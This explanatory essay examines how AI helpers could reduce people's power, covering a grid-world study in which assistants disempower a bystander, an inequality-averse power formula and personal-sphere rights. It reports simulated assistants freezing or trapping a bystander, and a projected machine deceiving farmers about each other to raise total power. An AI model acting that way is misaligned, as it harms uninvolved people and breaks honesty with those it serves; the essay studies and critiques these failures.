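A helper can also reduce someone's control by accident. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a simulated user, bystander and assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for a target square, and a new target appeared whenever one of them reached it. One version of the assistant learned to increase the user's effective empowerment, measured three steps ahead. Another tried to guess the user's goal and help her reach it. Neither version took the bystander's empowerment into account.

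Yang and colleagues counted the bystander as disempowered if her effective empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Increasing user's empowerment | Guessing user's goal |
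|---|---|---|
| **Push adjacent boxes** | 43% | 49% |
| **Push or pull adjacent boxes** | 56% | 61% |
| **Move any box** | 31% | 58% |
| **Move any box and freeze the bystander** | 27% | 96% |

The last row shows how much the assistant's aim can matter. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-guessing assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way, and froze her to remove it. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to stop her.

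In one of the worst layouts, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's target, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the target for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner. The assistant could have moved the box that trapped her but never did, because the user's target never appeared there.

It is debatable whether the assistant disempowered the bystander in the corner. She has less control than she would with an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes free her by luck, but no less than she would with no assistant. The percentages also don't show how much control bystanders lost. An assistant with no consistent effect on them might still leave them slightly worse off in about half the layouts, so the 96% is much better evidence of a problem than the 43%.

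In another test with 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of the 106 layouts in which the user-only version had disempowered the bystander, the new version increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer targets, and Yang and colleagues admit that there is no obviously correct way to weight one person against the other.

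People can also interfere with each other when no assistant is involved. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, each agent tries to increase its own empowerment, but the others' actions interfere with its control over its future. When the agents were two pendulums and one was much stronger, it came to dominate the other, but they cooperated when their strengths were similar. This might be a reason for a helper to keep people's power roughly equal, although simulated pendulums are weak evidence about how people behave.

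### Adding up power

A plain sum doesn't favour equality. It gives the same score to two people with 1 bit of power each as to one person with 2 bits and another with none. Heitzig and Potham combine people's goal-attainment power differently:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here I is one person's power in bits, the sum is over everyone, and ξ determines how much extra weight the formula gives to those with the least power. If ξ is 1, a person with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, a person with 1 bit adds 1/2, and a person with 2 bits adds 1/4. A larger sum means a lower P.

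Two people with 1 bit each therefore have a sum of 1, and P is 0. If one has 2 bits and the other none, the sum is 1.25 and P is about −0.32. No gain to the first person can make up for the second person's loss of their last bit, because the second person alone then adds 1 to the sum, which keeps P below 0.

This protection weakens as the number of people grows. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, so the sum is 1.5 and P is about −0.58. If a helper takes one person's last bit and raises the other two to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1.25 and P rises to −0.32, so the helper should do it. Heitzig and Potham prove that when everyone starts with 1 bit, gains to k other people can't justify taking someone's last bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person against gains to eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33, and the helper would then care about almost nobody except the least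 powerful.

Heitzig and Potham concede that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but think the idea of minimal individual rights can justify it. By their measure, someone with 10 bits could reliably attain any of 1,024 goals, and losing a bit would leave her with 512. Someone who loses her only bit goes from two goals to one and no longer has a choice. With ξ at 1, a helper would take a bit from each of 511 people who have 10 in order to raise one person from zero bits to one. That seems fair if the person with zero bits is locked in a cell and the extra bit would let her leave.

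The measure of individual power counts all goals alike, so a choice between two kinds of soup counts as much as any other one-bit choice, which seems absurd. Some people are also very hard to help. If expensive care could raise a severely brain-damaged patient from zero to a tenth of a bit, the formula would justify taking one bit from each of 68 people who have 10 bits each to pay for it.

The formula also makes the choice of who is on the list much more important. A hen with 1 bit would contribute as much to the sum as 512 people with 10 bits each. Adding anyone with a finite amount of power lowers P, so every birth would count as a loss, and a death that removed someone from the list as a gain. Neither can happen in Heitzig and Potham's model, because its list of people is fixed, but they expect problems with population ethics if the approach has to cover very large populations.

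The formula doesn't always favour equal shares. Suppose Ruth and a neighbour each have zero bits, and Tom has enough money to send only one of them abroad, which would give that person 3 bits. Half the money would help neither of them, so splitting it leaves P at −1. Giving it all to one of them raises P to about −0.17, so he should do that. In general, the machine splits resources equally unless power increases steeply enough with resources to make concentrating them worthwhile.

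Heitzig and Potham expect that the machine might also deceive people to raise the total, giving them false beliefs about each other in some situations where they would do badly by acting on accurate ones. Two farmers who share a well might each save water if they believed the other was saving it, so the machine might tell each that the other is. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the machine for any gap between what people believe about each other and what it believes about them.

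The formula doesn't seem to provide minimal individual rights. A right would protect a particular decision, such as Ruth's decision about her letter, whereas the formula protects an amount of power, and Ruth would still have plenty after Tom burned the letter. If burning it shamed two fathers into letting their daughters, who have much less power than Ruth, leave home, P would probably go up.

### Personal spheres

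A helper could treat some decisions as belonging to one person alone, instead of weighing people's power. Nozick answered Sen this way, arguing that people exercise their rights first, which settles some features of the world, and that any social ranking applies only to what remains. In Sen's example, Prude chooses not to read the book and Lewd chooses to read it, so nobody has to rank the three outcomes.

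This also deals with a puzzle of Gibbard's that doesn't involve the Pareto principle. Suppose Ann wants her walls to match Bill's, Bill wants his to differ from hers, and each can choose white or yellow. If both have white walls, Bill would rather change his to yellow. Ann would then rather change hers to yellow, Bill would rather change his back to white, and Ann would rather change hers back to white, which is where they started. No consistent ranking of the outcomes can therefore give each of them the final say over their own walls, but each can still have the means to paint them.

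When each person has a fixed sphere of decisions, a helper has much less to measure. Tom doesn't need to compare Ruth's power with anyone else's to know that he must post her letter, and no number of other letters can outweigh it. People can also plan better when they know which decisions nobody will take from them.

It is hard to draw the borders between people's domains. Under the 2024 proposal, people whose domains meet have to negotiate, but someone with nowhere to live can't wait as long as someone who already has the disputed field. A domain can also be miserably small. Raz's man in the pit may have complete authority over everything within reach, and leaving him there doesn't violate that authority.

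In Yang and colleagues' grid, freezing the bystander would clearly violate her sphere. Leaving her in the corner would not, unless she had a right to be rescued. Whether the assistant may stand on her target square depends on whose square it is, and a square in a shared corridor or meeting room may belong to nobody.

A helper could combine the two approaches by treating people's bodies, letters and votes as their own and weighing only the rest, such as money and time. Heitzig and Potham mention the similar-sounding option of using their long-term measure of total power as a constraint, for instance by forbidding the machine to let total power fall below its starting level. They warn that this constraint might be impossible to satisfy. It also wouldn't give anyone a sphere of their own, because the total can stay the same while one person loses power and another gains it. A separate minimum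 for each person would come closer and would get the man out of the pit, but it wouldn't protect Ruth's letter, since she could lose that decision and remain well above the minimum.
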